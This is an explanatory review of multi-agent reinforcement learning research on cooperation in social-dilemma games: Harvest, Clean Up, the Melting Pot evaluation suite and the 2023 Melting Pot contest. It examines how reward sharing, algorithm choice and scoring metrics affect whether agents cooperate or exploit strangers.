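Selfish agents still do badly in both games, so the early failures weren't specific to the algorithms of 2017 and 2018. On the open Harvest map, a single defector seriously hurts everyone because it takes the last apple in patch after patch. Splitting the orchard into two rooms limits the damage, because a defector that has emptied one room must find its way into the other. This may be why a small amount of sharing helps on the two-room map and does almost nothing on the open one.

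In Clean Up, agents did best when they shared rewards only partly. Agents that value all rewards equally have the strongest reason to clean, but each agent's reward then depends on what everyone does, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. An agent can also do nothing and still be rewarded. Full sharing may also divide the labour unevenly. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), every group trained on collective reward that scored more than 20 points in Clean Up had at least one agent that collected no apples.

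Selfish agents may have got zero in Clean Up because they never learned that cleaning can help, rather than because they knew how to clean and chose not to. In this version, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, so an agent that tries cleaning alone learns that cleaning is useless. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) tested two agents on a different map and found that selfish learning produced one cleaner and one free-rider in all ten runs. The cleaner in a pair evidently gets enough of the extra apples to make cleaning worthwhile.

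Wei and colleagues also tested the inequality penalties again, with less encouraging results. In two-player Harvest, agents with the penalties collected 0.43 apples a step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents. Both groups harvested more at first and then less as training continued. The penalties don't discourage two agents from stripping an orchard if they do it equally fast, and equality was above 0.9 for both groups. Agents that also valued each other's rewards collected 0.72. This suggests that a dislike of inequality is not a dependable substitute for caring about the total harvest, though it doesn't overturn the 2018 result, which involved five agents and relied on one of them fining the others.

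*Gossip Agents*, a newer paper, reports the same tragedy in its Harvest experiments but no recovery. With ten selfish agents, the average return per agent reached about 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. Sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260, which means the agents went from harvesting throughout the episode to taking most of the apples in the first half. As in the 2017 study, they could tag each other and learned with deep Q-networks.

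Overharvesting can also be temporary. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which trains agents with a fairness objective, reports that the apples at first ran out sooner as agents learned to harvest efficiently, but later in training lasted until the end of the episode.

In other recent work, Caftory and colleagues trained a network to predict which episodes would score better on a group measure, such as efficiency or equality, and used its predictions as each agent's reward. The agents learned to leave apples alone when few remained. The team tested the method only in Harvest and calls it a proof of concept.

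Reputation can have a similar effect. In Clean Up, agents with a built-in motive to seek a good reputation cooperated much as human players do, according to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). In *Gossip Agents*, an agent's reward in Harvest depended partly on its reputation, which suffered if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view. Average returns rose above 110, more than twice the selfish level. Returns were highest when all agents shared their opinions of each other, but rewards were then less equal, possibly because everyone targeted an agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to recover.

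## Melting Pot, which compared learning algorithms across many games

Most of the Harvest and Clean Up experiments scored agents in the groups they had trained in. A group that learns to leave apples growing may do so only because its members have adapted to each other, and a few greedy newcomers could end that cooperation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested trained agents with others they had not trained with. It compared several learning algorithms across 21 games, which also shows whether a stronger algorithm makes agents more cooperative in some games than in others.

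### Training in one group and testing in another

Melting Pot calls a game world, with its map, objects and rules, a substrate. Researchers first train a population of agents in a substrate for as long as they like. They then test some of these agents, the focal population, in the same substrate alongside agents they have never trained with, the background population. The focal agents can't learn during the test. A substrate combined with a particular background population is a scenario.

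Leibo and colleagues explain the purpose with self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and they have to drive well in both cases. Melting Pot has a type of scenario for each case, and another for a road with nothing else on it:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the strangers. This tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders.
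- In visitor mode, strangers outnumber the focal agents, which have to fit in with the strangers' habits.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one trained agent. This tests what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

The main score is the focal agents' per-capita return:

R̄ = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ

Here m is the number of focal players, Rᵢ is player i's expected total reward in an episode, and the sum covers only focal players. If four focal agents earn 20 each while 12 strangers earn 50 each, the score is 20. An agent can therefore raise the score by helping everyone or by taking from the strangers.

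The test draws each focal player at random from the trained population. If a group has learned to rely on one member to clean the river, the draw may leave that member out. The test therefore favours agents that can do whatever job is needed.

The researchers also used training to produce most of the strangers. They rewarded some agents for a chosen behaviour, such as playing "rock" in a version of rock, paper, scissors, and used short scripts to combine simple behaviours into complex ones. For example, one stranger in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning. They made about 85 scenarios this way.

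### Equal networks, different algorithms

Leibo and colleagues compared three algorithms. A3C was a well-established general method. V-MPO was newer and among the best on many single-agent tests. OPRE was designed for multiplayer games and chose among 16 learned sub-policies.

All three had image-processing layers of the same size and a recurrent layer of 128 units for memory, so the comparison is of capability, not capacity. The memory also let these agents respond to what another player had done earlier in the episode, which the 2017 agents could not do.

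The team used each algorithm to train one group of agents per substrate, and each agent trained for a billion steps. The team also trained reward-sharing versions, which it called prosocial, except in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Two other kinds of agent gave a rough scale for the scores. One acted at random, and the other, called an exploiter, was a selfish A3C agent trained directly on the test scenario, including its strangers. For overall comparisons, the team rescaled the returns so that the worst agent in each scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1, but the 2021 figures below are raw returns.

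V-MPO had the best average score, mainly because of its scores in competitive games. In King of the Hill, two teams of four fight to control the centre of the map in episodes of 1,000 steps. Against one unfamiliar team, V-MPO agents averaged −3, which is nearly a draw, while A3C and OPRE agents averaged −970 and −978. Against another, V-MPO won by 628 and the other two lost by about 900.

In mixed-motive games, the three algorithms performed similarly on average, though not in every game. In Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms and earn rewards from the walls and other resources they claim. They can live in peace or break through the walls and invade other rooms. Selfish A3C agents averaged 236 in training, while selfish V-MPO agents averaged 54. V-MPO agents that shared rewards averaged 233, so the algorithm could evidently learn to claim territory. Fighting is a plausible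 cause of the selfish V-MPO agents' low score, but with only one training run, the score could also have been bad luck.

### An open orchard and an orchard with rooms

Commons Harvest gives the clearest evidence that the effect of a better algorithm depends on the game. It is a 16-player version of the game of renewable apples, in which a patch never grows back once agents have stripped it. The open map has no barriers. In the closed map, the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend by firing at anyone who comes down the corridor. In a third map, Partnership, each room has two entrances, so two agents are needed to defend it.

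The table shows the average return per focal agent. The first row for each map comes from training, and the others from tests with strangers that fire readily.

| Map and company | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | A3C, sharing | OPRE, sharing | V-MPO, sharing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, own group | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 51.2 | 64.0 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Open, 2 strangers | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 23.7 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
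| Open, 6 strangers | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Closed, own group | 50.6 | 52.9 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed, 2 strangers | 48.3 | 47.6 | 96.8 | 13.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Closed, 6 strangers | 42.5 | 37.0 | 91.4 | 8.0 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Closed, 12 strangers | 44.0 | 34.4 | 81.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Partnership, own group | 19.5 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 39.5 | 45.3 | 0.2 |

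On the open map, selfish agents trained for a billion steps collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random. Like the untrained agents in the earlier commons game, the random agents were too clumsy to do much damage.

The three selfish algorithms also scored almost exactly the same. The 16 agents in each group collected about 16 apples each, or about 260 in total. The most likely explanation is that every group ate the apples present at the start and got very little from regrowth. A faster harvester could then gain only at the expense of others in its group, without changing the average, so this score could not reflect whatever made V-MPO stronger elsewhere.

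On the closed map, V-MPO averaged 99 and the other selfish algorithms about half as much. As in the earlier commons game, agents that could keep others out had reason to let their apples grow. Leibo and colleagues describe this as turning one hard problem for many agents into separate, easier problems for one agent each. An agent then earns more reward by learning to defend a room and harvest it slowly, which V-MPO evidently learned to do better than the others.

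Raw scores are best compared within a map, because the layouts differ in more than whether an agent can defend its apples. Random agents' scores fell from 30 to 0.3 on the closed map, probably because they rarely wandered into a room.

The Partnership map supports the same explanation. Each room there needed two defenders, and V-MPO's average fell to 21, barely above those of the other two algorithms. An agent had to rely on a partner to guard the other entrance and leave enough apples. The researchers knew from earlier work that such trust was hard to produce. To create trustworthy strangers for the tests, they penalised agents in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room, so that each kept to its own half.

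High scores on the closed map don't show that the agents treated each other well. An average of 99 could mean that every agent got 99 apples, or that half got 198 and half got none. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, an expanded version of the suite, acknowledge that the score doesn't reflect how rewards are distributed. They add that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms, which might yield as many apples with less inequality, but they have never seen agents learn to do so by themselves.

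Reward-sharing agents had the opposite results, doing best on the open map and worst on the closed one. An agent that values everyone's apples equally gains nothing by keeping a room for itself, so it has less reason to learn to defend one. In the SocialJax experiments, however, which used different training methods, full reward sharing produced far more apples than selfish learning on a map with two rooms.

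The sharing agents' restraint on the open map also became a disadvantage when there were more greedy strangers. With two of these strangers among the 16 players, the sharing agents still did at least as well as selfish agents. With six, all three sharing groups did worse than their selfish counterparts. The selfish agents took what they could before the apples ran out, while the sharing agents probably left apples that the strangers then ate.

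### Why training on the test didn't help

On the open map with two strangers, exploiters averaged 16.1, despite the apparently unfair advantage of having trained with those strangers. Selfish A3C agents that had never met the strangers also averaged 16.1, while V-MPO agents that shared rewards averaged 24.5.

In these scenarios several exploiters play at once, each learning from its own reward. Learning how the strangers behave doesn't resolve the dilemma among the exploiters, because each still has reason to take the last apple before another exploiter does.

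In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. The extra training on the test taught the exploiters to take full advantage of other agents' cooperation, but not to cooperate themselves. In one scenario, four focal agents play with three strangers that never clean. The exploiters earned nothing there, while the three reward-sharing groups averaged 4, 19 and 28. In another, three focal agents join four strangers that spend most of their time cleaning, and the exploiters averaged 723, almost twice as much as the best of the other agents.

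Exploiters also failed in some competitive games, for a different reason. Their opponents were strong from the start, so an untrained exploiter rarely won and had little success to learn from. Agents that train against each other improve together, so they always face opponents at about their own level.

### Reward-sharing agents in Clean Up

The selfish versions of A3C, OPRE and V-MPO all failed to learn Clean Up, averaging 0 in training, while their reward-sharing versions averaged 37, 73 and 189, respectively. With shared rewards, an agent that cleans is rewarded whenever any agent eats an apple.

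V-MPO did no better than the other two algorithms when its agents were selfish, but it earned more than twice as much as either when they shared rewards.

In the universalization test, all seven players were copies of one V-MPO agent that shared rewards, and the average fell from 189 to 14. Leibo and colleagues use such drops to detect division of labour. If some members had learned mainly to clean and others mainly to eat, copies of a cleaner would leave the apples uneaten, while copies of an eater would have no apples because none of them cleaned.

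### Reward-sharing agents among strangers

Several Melting Pot games put a payoff matrix into a world where agents move around. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight agents pick up "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one hits another with a beam, the game rewards both according to the tokens they hold. The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation (R), 0 for cooperating with a defector (S), 4 for defecting against a cooperator (T) and 1 for mutual defection (P). An agent's mix of tokens determines how far it cooperates. Suppose one agent holds three cooperate tokens and one defect token, and the other holds one of each. The first is 75 per cent cooperative and receives 1.75, while the second is 50 per cent cooperative and receives 2.75. The agent with the lower reward also leaves the game for 200 steps.

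The Stag Hunt version pays 4 each if both hunt the stag. An agent that chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one that hunts the stag alone gets nothing. The OPRE results show how sharply the value of reward sharing depended on company:

| Game and company | Selfish OPRE | Reward-sharing OPRE |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, own group | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
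| Prisoner's Dilemma, visited by two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Stag Hunt, own group | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |

Leibo and colleagues explain that reward-sharing agents had learned only to cooperate, because no agent tried to exploit them in training, so defectors could exploit them in the test. This fits the result with the hare hunters, where an agent that keeps hunting the stag earns nothing.

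It doesn't explain why the same agents did badly among stag hunters, which weren't trying to exploit anyone. The agents may have been too passive. With shared rewards, an agent in training earns just as much when two others meet as when it takes part, so it has little reason to start an encounter. But a tie counts against the agent that was hit, so an agent that waits for others to fire will be removed for 200 steps even after perfect cooperation, and a visitor's score includes only its own rewards. The paper mentions this "lazy agent" problem as a general drawback of shared rewards, but doesn't report which agents started the encounters.

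In visitor and evenly split scenarios, the strangers earned more on average with reward-sharing agents than with selfish ones, except in games of cooking and chemistry, where the reward-sharing agents had not learned the task and were poor partners. The strangers' rewards were usually about as equal with reward-sharing agents as with selfish ones. In the Chicken game, the strangers earned much more in total with reward-sharing agents, but their rewards were slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a cooperator to exploit.

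The main score leaves out these benefits. According to the paper, a rational visitor to a group of unconditional cooperators should exploit them, and a selfish agent that does so gets a high score. Melting Pot therefore measures how well agents do for themselves and their own population. Doing well means cooperating in some scenarios and defecting in others.

### What Melting Pot 2.0 changed

Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They also added support for games in which players have different roles, and trained each algorithm three times on each substrate instead of once.

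The ranking of the algorithms changed between 2021 and 2022, with A3C, now renamed ACB, coming first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. The most likely reason is that all three had a component called PopArt in 2022, while only V-MPO had it in 2021. PopArt rescales an agent's estimates of future reward, so the same training settings work in games where returns are in single figures and in games where they are in the hundreds.

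PopArt may therefore also explain some of V-MPO's lead on the closed Commons Harvest map in 2021. The evidence is indirect, because the team retuned the training settings and added new games at the same time. The team also warns against treating the results as a final ranking. If a normalising component can reverse the algorithms' ranking, a difference between two of them in a social dilemma may be weak evidence of how each handles other agents.

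The results for selfish and reward-sharing agents replicated better. Reward-sharing agents again did worse overall, and again only they did significantly better than random in Clean Up. They also did best on the open and Partnership maps of Commons Harvest. The open map now had five focal agents and two strangers, so 29 per cent of the players were strangers. In the 2021 scenarios, sharing helped when two of the 16 players were strangers (13 per cent) and hurt when six were (38 per cent).

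Reward-sharing agents now did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, where they had often done badly with strangers in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues don't explain the change, and the new scenarios, roles and training methods make a direct comparison difficult. They conclude that agents need to balance self-interest and concern for others according to circumstances.

Rescaled scores can also be misleading. In Coins, players lose reward when a partner takes coins of their colour. Random agents score so badly that every trained agent appears to do well, though on inspection none had learned to cooperate.

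### Better scores since 2022

Recent studies usually test only a few substrates each and use different scales, so no single method is the best on the whole suite. On the open Commons Harvest map, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reported an average score of 1.63 for its agents, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter scores 1. None of the other methods tested in the paper scored above 0.94.

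The method changes which actions an agent learns to repeat. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the agent would otherwise expect. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage alignment also considers the advantage to the other player. Leaving out discounting, the agent learns from

A* = A₁ + β × (sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂

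where A₁ is the action's advantage to the agent, A₂ is the other player's advantage at that step, and β sets how much the second term counts. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.3 and the other player's advantage is 0.5, with β at 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, A* is −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, and the agent becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −2, A* is −1.3, and it becomes less likely to. The agent thus helps others when things have gone well for it and withdraws help when they haven't. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way roughly copied their partner's last move.

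In Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues got three different societies by changing β:

| Value of β | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ate the apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | Guarded a bush each, fired at intruders and harvested with moderate restraint |
| 2 | Moved between bushes along set paths and left some apples on each |

The agents that guarded bushes scored 1.63, the highest test score on the open map, and their guarding made that map more like the closed one. Agents that moved between bushes had the highest return on the team's prosocial measure but a lower test score. The 1.63 is a best case because the team chose the best of ten trained agents, following the protocol of a 2023 Melting Pot contest. The agents also trained in groups of five current agents and two earlier versions, the same proportions as in the test.

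Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, trained a single agent to adapt to unfamiliar players. It stores examples of how others have behaved, looks up similar cases during play and uses them to generate some of its own network's weights. The team tested it on one scenario from each of six substrates. These are its average rewards and those of the strongest rival method, with the standard deviation across four training runs:

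| Game | New method | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 233 ± 29 | 152 ± 43 |
| Chicken | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 9.8 ± 1.4 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 |

The difference in Stag Hunt is small compared with the variation between runs. Removing the component that generates weights cut the agent's reward by about half in both Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so adapting to other players seems to have mattered.

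In Chicken, the new, more capable agent scored higher than the rival methods partly because it sometimes defected. It cooperated or defected depending on its partner, while the rivals tended to settle on mutual cooperation, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason for the rivals' lower scores.

Other recent results come from training, not from encounters with unfamiliar agents. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) removes a cyclic component from agents' learning updates and got the best final returns in Clean Up and a cooking game. Ordinary independent learners reached 84 per cent of the new method's return in Clean Up and 31 per cent in the cooking game. They matched it in Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

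*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares ways of making agents care about each other. Of all the methods tested in Commons Harvest, a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about the others, had the highest return for the worst-off agent and the highest Nash welfare. Nash welfare multiplies the agents' returns together, so it penalises leaving any agent with little. Another method ended with a collective return of −1,935, which was possible only because its agents were firing at each other. The paper therefore doesn't treat high welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

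## The 2023 Melting Pot contest, where high scores did not mean cooperation

In 2023, researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation ran a contest to encourage agents that cooperate well. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, and the organizers awarded prizes based on Melting Pot's main score, the average return of the focal agents. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team trained no agents, and that unfamiliar agents often earned little when playing with the highest-scoring entries.

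### A definition with two requirements and a score with one

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. By social welfare they mean the total reward of all the players, including strangers.

The contest score covered only the first requirement. It averaged the focal agents' per-capita return over the scenarios and left out the strangers' rewards.

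The organisers relied on their choice of scenarios to close the gap between scoring well and cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's entry page, *Cooperative AI Contest*, said that agents must cooperate in these settings to attain a high per-capita return. The contest report gives a weaker condition, that an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. But an agent that can do well by cooperating may do better by not cooperating.

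Agapiou and colleagues had already described such cases in their notes on the public scenarios:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, a lone visitor among seven unconditional cooperators earns the most by always defecting.
- In Clean Up, some strangers clean the river whenever enough others do. Visitors need to help only once, at the start. The strangers then keep each other cleaning, and the visitors can free-ride.
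- In Territory: Rooms, a lone visitor among eight players that do nothing can take a very large share of the map.

These cases don't make selfishness the best policy overall, because an agent doesn't know which strangers it will meet. In other Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, the strangers respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the episode. Whether cooperation earned a higher average score than selfishness depended on the mix of scenarios.

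Agapiou and colleagues had also proposed the background players' return as a secondary measure, since harm to them might indicate how agents would affect people. They kept the focal return as the main measure partly because total reward is useless in zero-sum games, but none of the contest's four games was zero-sum.

### Four games and three rounds

| Game | Players | How they earn reward | Obstacle to cooperation |
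|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Comparing collected tokens with another player's | Defecting pays more against any partner |
| Clean Up | 7 | Eating apples | Cleaning the river earns nothing |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eating ripe berries | Planting earns nothing, and players prefer different colours |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Painting walls and holding them | A player can gain by invading its neighbours |

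Allelopathic Harvest combines a free-rider problem with a disagreement about what to grow. The field has 348 berry plants, at first 116 each of red, green and blue. At each step, an unripe berry's chance of ripening is five in a million multiplied by the number of plants of its colour. With the starting mix, about 0.20 berries ripen per step when the whole field is unripe. If the players replant the whole field in one colour, that rises to about 0.61, three times as many.

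Half the players get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half prefer green in the same way. If the whole field turns red, the berries that ripen at each step are worth 0.61 to a player who prefers green, compared with 0.27 in the original mix. Both groups therefore gain if the field becomes all red or all green, but each group wants its own color, and each player would rather eat while others plant.

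In Territory: Rooms, a player hit twice by another leaves the game permanently, and others can then claim its walls. In most other Melting Pot games, a player that is hit returns after a while.

According to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, the organisers made scores comparable by rescaling them in each scenario. The worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline again scored 0 and the best scored 1, but entries could score below 0 or above 1. The organisers averaged the scenarios within each game and then averaged the four games.

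There were three rounds:

1. In the development round, teams could test up to two entries a day on 22 public scenarios. Of 73 teams, 8 beat the best baseline.
2. In the practice round, 23 teams received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and had ten days to improve their entries. Again, 8 beat the best baseline.
3. In the final round, each of the 23 teams chose up to three of its existing entries. The organisers ran these on 51 hidden scenarios, mostly for 80 episodes each, and counted each team's best result. Once more, 8 teams beat the best baseline.

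The final test's 51 scenarios included the 12 practice scenarios, so teams had already tuned their entries with feedback on almost a quarter of the test, although they never saw the code for the unfamiliar agents. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the hidden scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. The final test may therefore have rewarded tuning to known situations too much for a test of adapting to unfamiliar partners.

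### The winner wrote rules instead of training agents

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game. Hand-written rules are easy to improve because a developer can watch a program fail in one scenario and add a rule for that case. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage if the games' rules had been harder for people to understand.

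In Clean Up, the team's agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others become full-time harvesters. A cleaner goes to eat apples if it sees no dirt for 20 steps, or once it has seen enough other players in the water. It returns to cleaning if it sees no apples for three steps.

Identical copies of the program therefore take different jobs depending on where they stand. Copies of a single reward-sharing agent had apparently failed to do this in the 2021 tests.

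In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent eats the nearest ripe berry, or turns unripe berries red if none are ripe. It also fires at any green player in range. The team also submitted a version that prefers green.

The team's Prisoner's Dilemma program collects red tokens when it can see any and green ones otherwise. After collecting two of either colour, it approaches another player. According to Agapiou and colleagues, red tokens stand for defection, so the program mostly defects, even against its own copies. Every player starts with one token of each colour, so two copies that each add two red tokens are both 75 per cent defectors. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 for R, S, T and P, each earns about 1.69. If each had added two green tokens instead, each would earn about 2.69.

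This may help explain why the winner did worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma among the eight entries that the organisers analysed in detail. The top two teams both ranked highly by excelling in a few games while doing badly in others. All eight entries had low estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Allelopathic Harvest, but their estimated ability in Clean Up varied widely. A low-ranking team's entry was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest.

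This was possible because the contest averaged each entry's scores over the four games. An entry that scores 2.4, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.5 averages 1.3 and beats an entry that scores 1.2 in every game, even though the first entry falls short of the best baseline in two games.

### Recognising insiders and removing outsiders

The program for Territory: Rooms has each agent start by turning and firing paint in a set order. An agent that sees a neighbour doing something else classifies the neighbour as an outsider. Agents can see only about four of the other eight players at the start, so they also fire paint as a greeting when they first meet another player later. A player that fires paint more than eight times must be an outsider, because an insider has only eight others to greet.

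The agents then paint over outsiders' walls but not each other's, and from step 70 they break through walls to reach more territory. They also hunt outsiders they can reach, staying out of range of an outsider's beam and taking advantage of the delay between shots.

As an example of where such tactics can lead, Trivedi and colleagues describe two focal agents that removed the only background player and then divided the territory peacefully. The two coordinated well with each other, but they had eliminated the one stranger they were supposed to get along with.

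A hypothetical example shows why this raises the score. Each painted wall yields an average of 0.01 reward per step once the paint dries. Suppose two focal agents and one stranger hold ten walls each. If the focal agents remove the stranger and take five of its walls each, each focal agent's average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per step once the new paint dries.

| Reward per step | Before | After |
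|---|---|---|
| Each focal agent | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The stranger | 0.10 | 0 |
| All three players | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The contest score rises by half. The organisers' own measure of social welfare would not show the harm either, because total reward stays the same. The harm would show up in the stranger's return and in Nash welfare, which falls to zero here.

Among the top 12 teams, when focal agents earned high returns, the background players often earned low ones. This problem was worse for hand-written entries than for learned ones. In Territory: Rooms, some of this is unavoidable because walls are limited, so an agent that claims more leaves fewer for others even if it never attacks. In Clean Up, by contrast, a focal agent that cleans can raise everyone's return.

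Agents can recognise their own side without harming outsiders. In one Clean Up scenario, the strangers start cleaning when a focal agent does. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, got the strangers to clean, and then switched to eating apples full time. Trivedi and colleagues note that this isn't necessarily antisocial. The focal agents leave the work to the strangers, but they also get them to clean a river that might otherwise have stayed dirty.

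The organisers drew three lessons:

- Hand-written policies overfitted to the focal return more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for people writing programs that did.
- Ranking teams within each game would have stopped them from winning by excelling in only a few.
- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than a single score.

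They planned to apply these lessons in a successor contest for language-model agents. It would run in Concordia, the text simulation used in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

### Estimating abilities from the scores

An average score can't show whether an entry did well where cooperation was needed or where it wasn't. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two cases with a statistical model called a measurement layout. All five researchers had also worked on the organisers' report.

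The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, from a list of 16. Tešić and colleagues cut this list to seven. They first removed three demands that always appeared in the same scenarios as another demand. They then removed six whose presence did not go with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. The remaining seven were prosocial newcomers, visiting, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

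The model gives each entry eight main numbers between 0 and 1. Seven are abilities, written θ, one for each demand. The eighth is the base chance, ρ, which stands in for an ability whenever the corresponding demand is absent. The predicted score in a scenario is the product of seven factors:

predicted score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

where λⱼ is θⱼ if demand j is present and ρ if it is absent. The observed scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, scatter around this prediction. The team fitted a separate model to each of 26 entries from 12 teams, using 80 per cent of the data and keeping the rest to test its predictions.

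In an invented example, entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 on every demand, and entry B has a base chance of 0.85 and an ability of 0.8.

| Demands present | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 | 0.85⁷ = 0.32 |
| One | 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37 | 0.85⁶ × 0.8 = 0.30 |
| Two | 0.95⁵ × 0.5² = 0.19 | 0.85⁵ × 0.8² = 0.28 |

B handles social demands much better than A, but it outscores A only in scenarios with two of them. A's lead in scenarios with no social demands is about four times B's lead in scenarios with two. If a contest used only these two kinds of scenario, B would have the higher average only if more than about 81 per cent of them had two demands. The less cooperative entry can therefore score higher overall even if many scenarios require cooperation.

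The model raises the base chance to a power of up to seven, so the predicted score can be much lower than the base chance. When no demands are present, a base chance of 0.84 implies a score of about 0.30, and a base chance of 0.74 implies about 0.12.

### Better at visiting, worse at reciprocity

In the real data, higher-scoring entries had higher base chances and were stronger in some abilities. But some lower-scoring entries did better than some higher-scoring ones on convention following, reciprocity and prosocial newcomers. The entries hardly differed on teaching, forgiveness and time pressure.

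Estimates for the winning team's best entry and for one from Team 5, which scored lower, show the pattern:

| | Winner | Team 5 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Visiting | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.63 |

With these numbers, the model predicts that the winner leads 0.29 to 0.22 in a scenario with no demands and 0.33 to 0.19 when visiting is the only demand. It predicts that Team 5's entry leads 0.18 to 0.14 when reciprocity is the only demand.

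Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. They add that several learned entries also had high base chances, so these may have specialised in the same way as the hand-written programs.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Some of the demands appear in only a handful of scenarios, so the base chance is used for many of the seven factors. An entry that scores well everywhere will get a high base chance almost automatically, whether or not it was designed for scenarios that need no cooperation. The lower reciprocity estimate is more informative, because general skill would not produce it.

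A scenario with none of the seven demands may still require another kind of cooperation. The team dropped six other demands, including flexibility, because they did not lower scores. If most entries were good at meeting a demand, the scenarios with it would not have had lower scores, and the selection rule would have discarded that demand. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded demands might also represent important abilities.

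The labels also overlap. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism occur in exactly the same scenarios, so the estimate for time pressure could equally describe either of the others. The same is true of teaching and sanctioning. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to, so if a demand appears mainly in one game, an entry that plays that game badly for any reason will seem to lack the matching ability.

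For several entries, the labels predicted scores poorly, and for two of the weakest, the model predicted scores no better than the entry's average would. Tešić and colleagues therefore drew conclusions only about entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. Their appendix lists estimates for all 26 entries, so some comparisons between them are less reliable than others.

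A more basic difficulty is that the abilities are estimated from the focal return, the same score that had failed to register harm to background players. The winner's 0.97 for visiting means its agents kept scoring well when they were in the minority, which they could have done either by fitting in with the background players or by exploiting them. Applying the same model to the background players' returns would help to show which of these happened.

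### Less cooperation, or a poor measure of it

The contest doesn't provide a clean test of whether capability harms cooperation. The entries differed in their methods, their designers' effort and the behaviour the designers wanted, and nobody varied ability alone. Even the learned entries partly reflected their designers' choices. In Territory: Rooms, for example, the team Tess-v1 gave its agents a reward of 1 for removing another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

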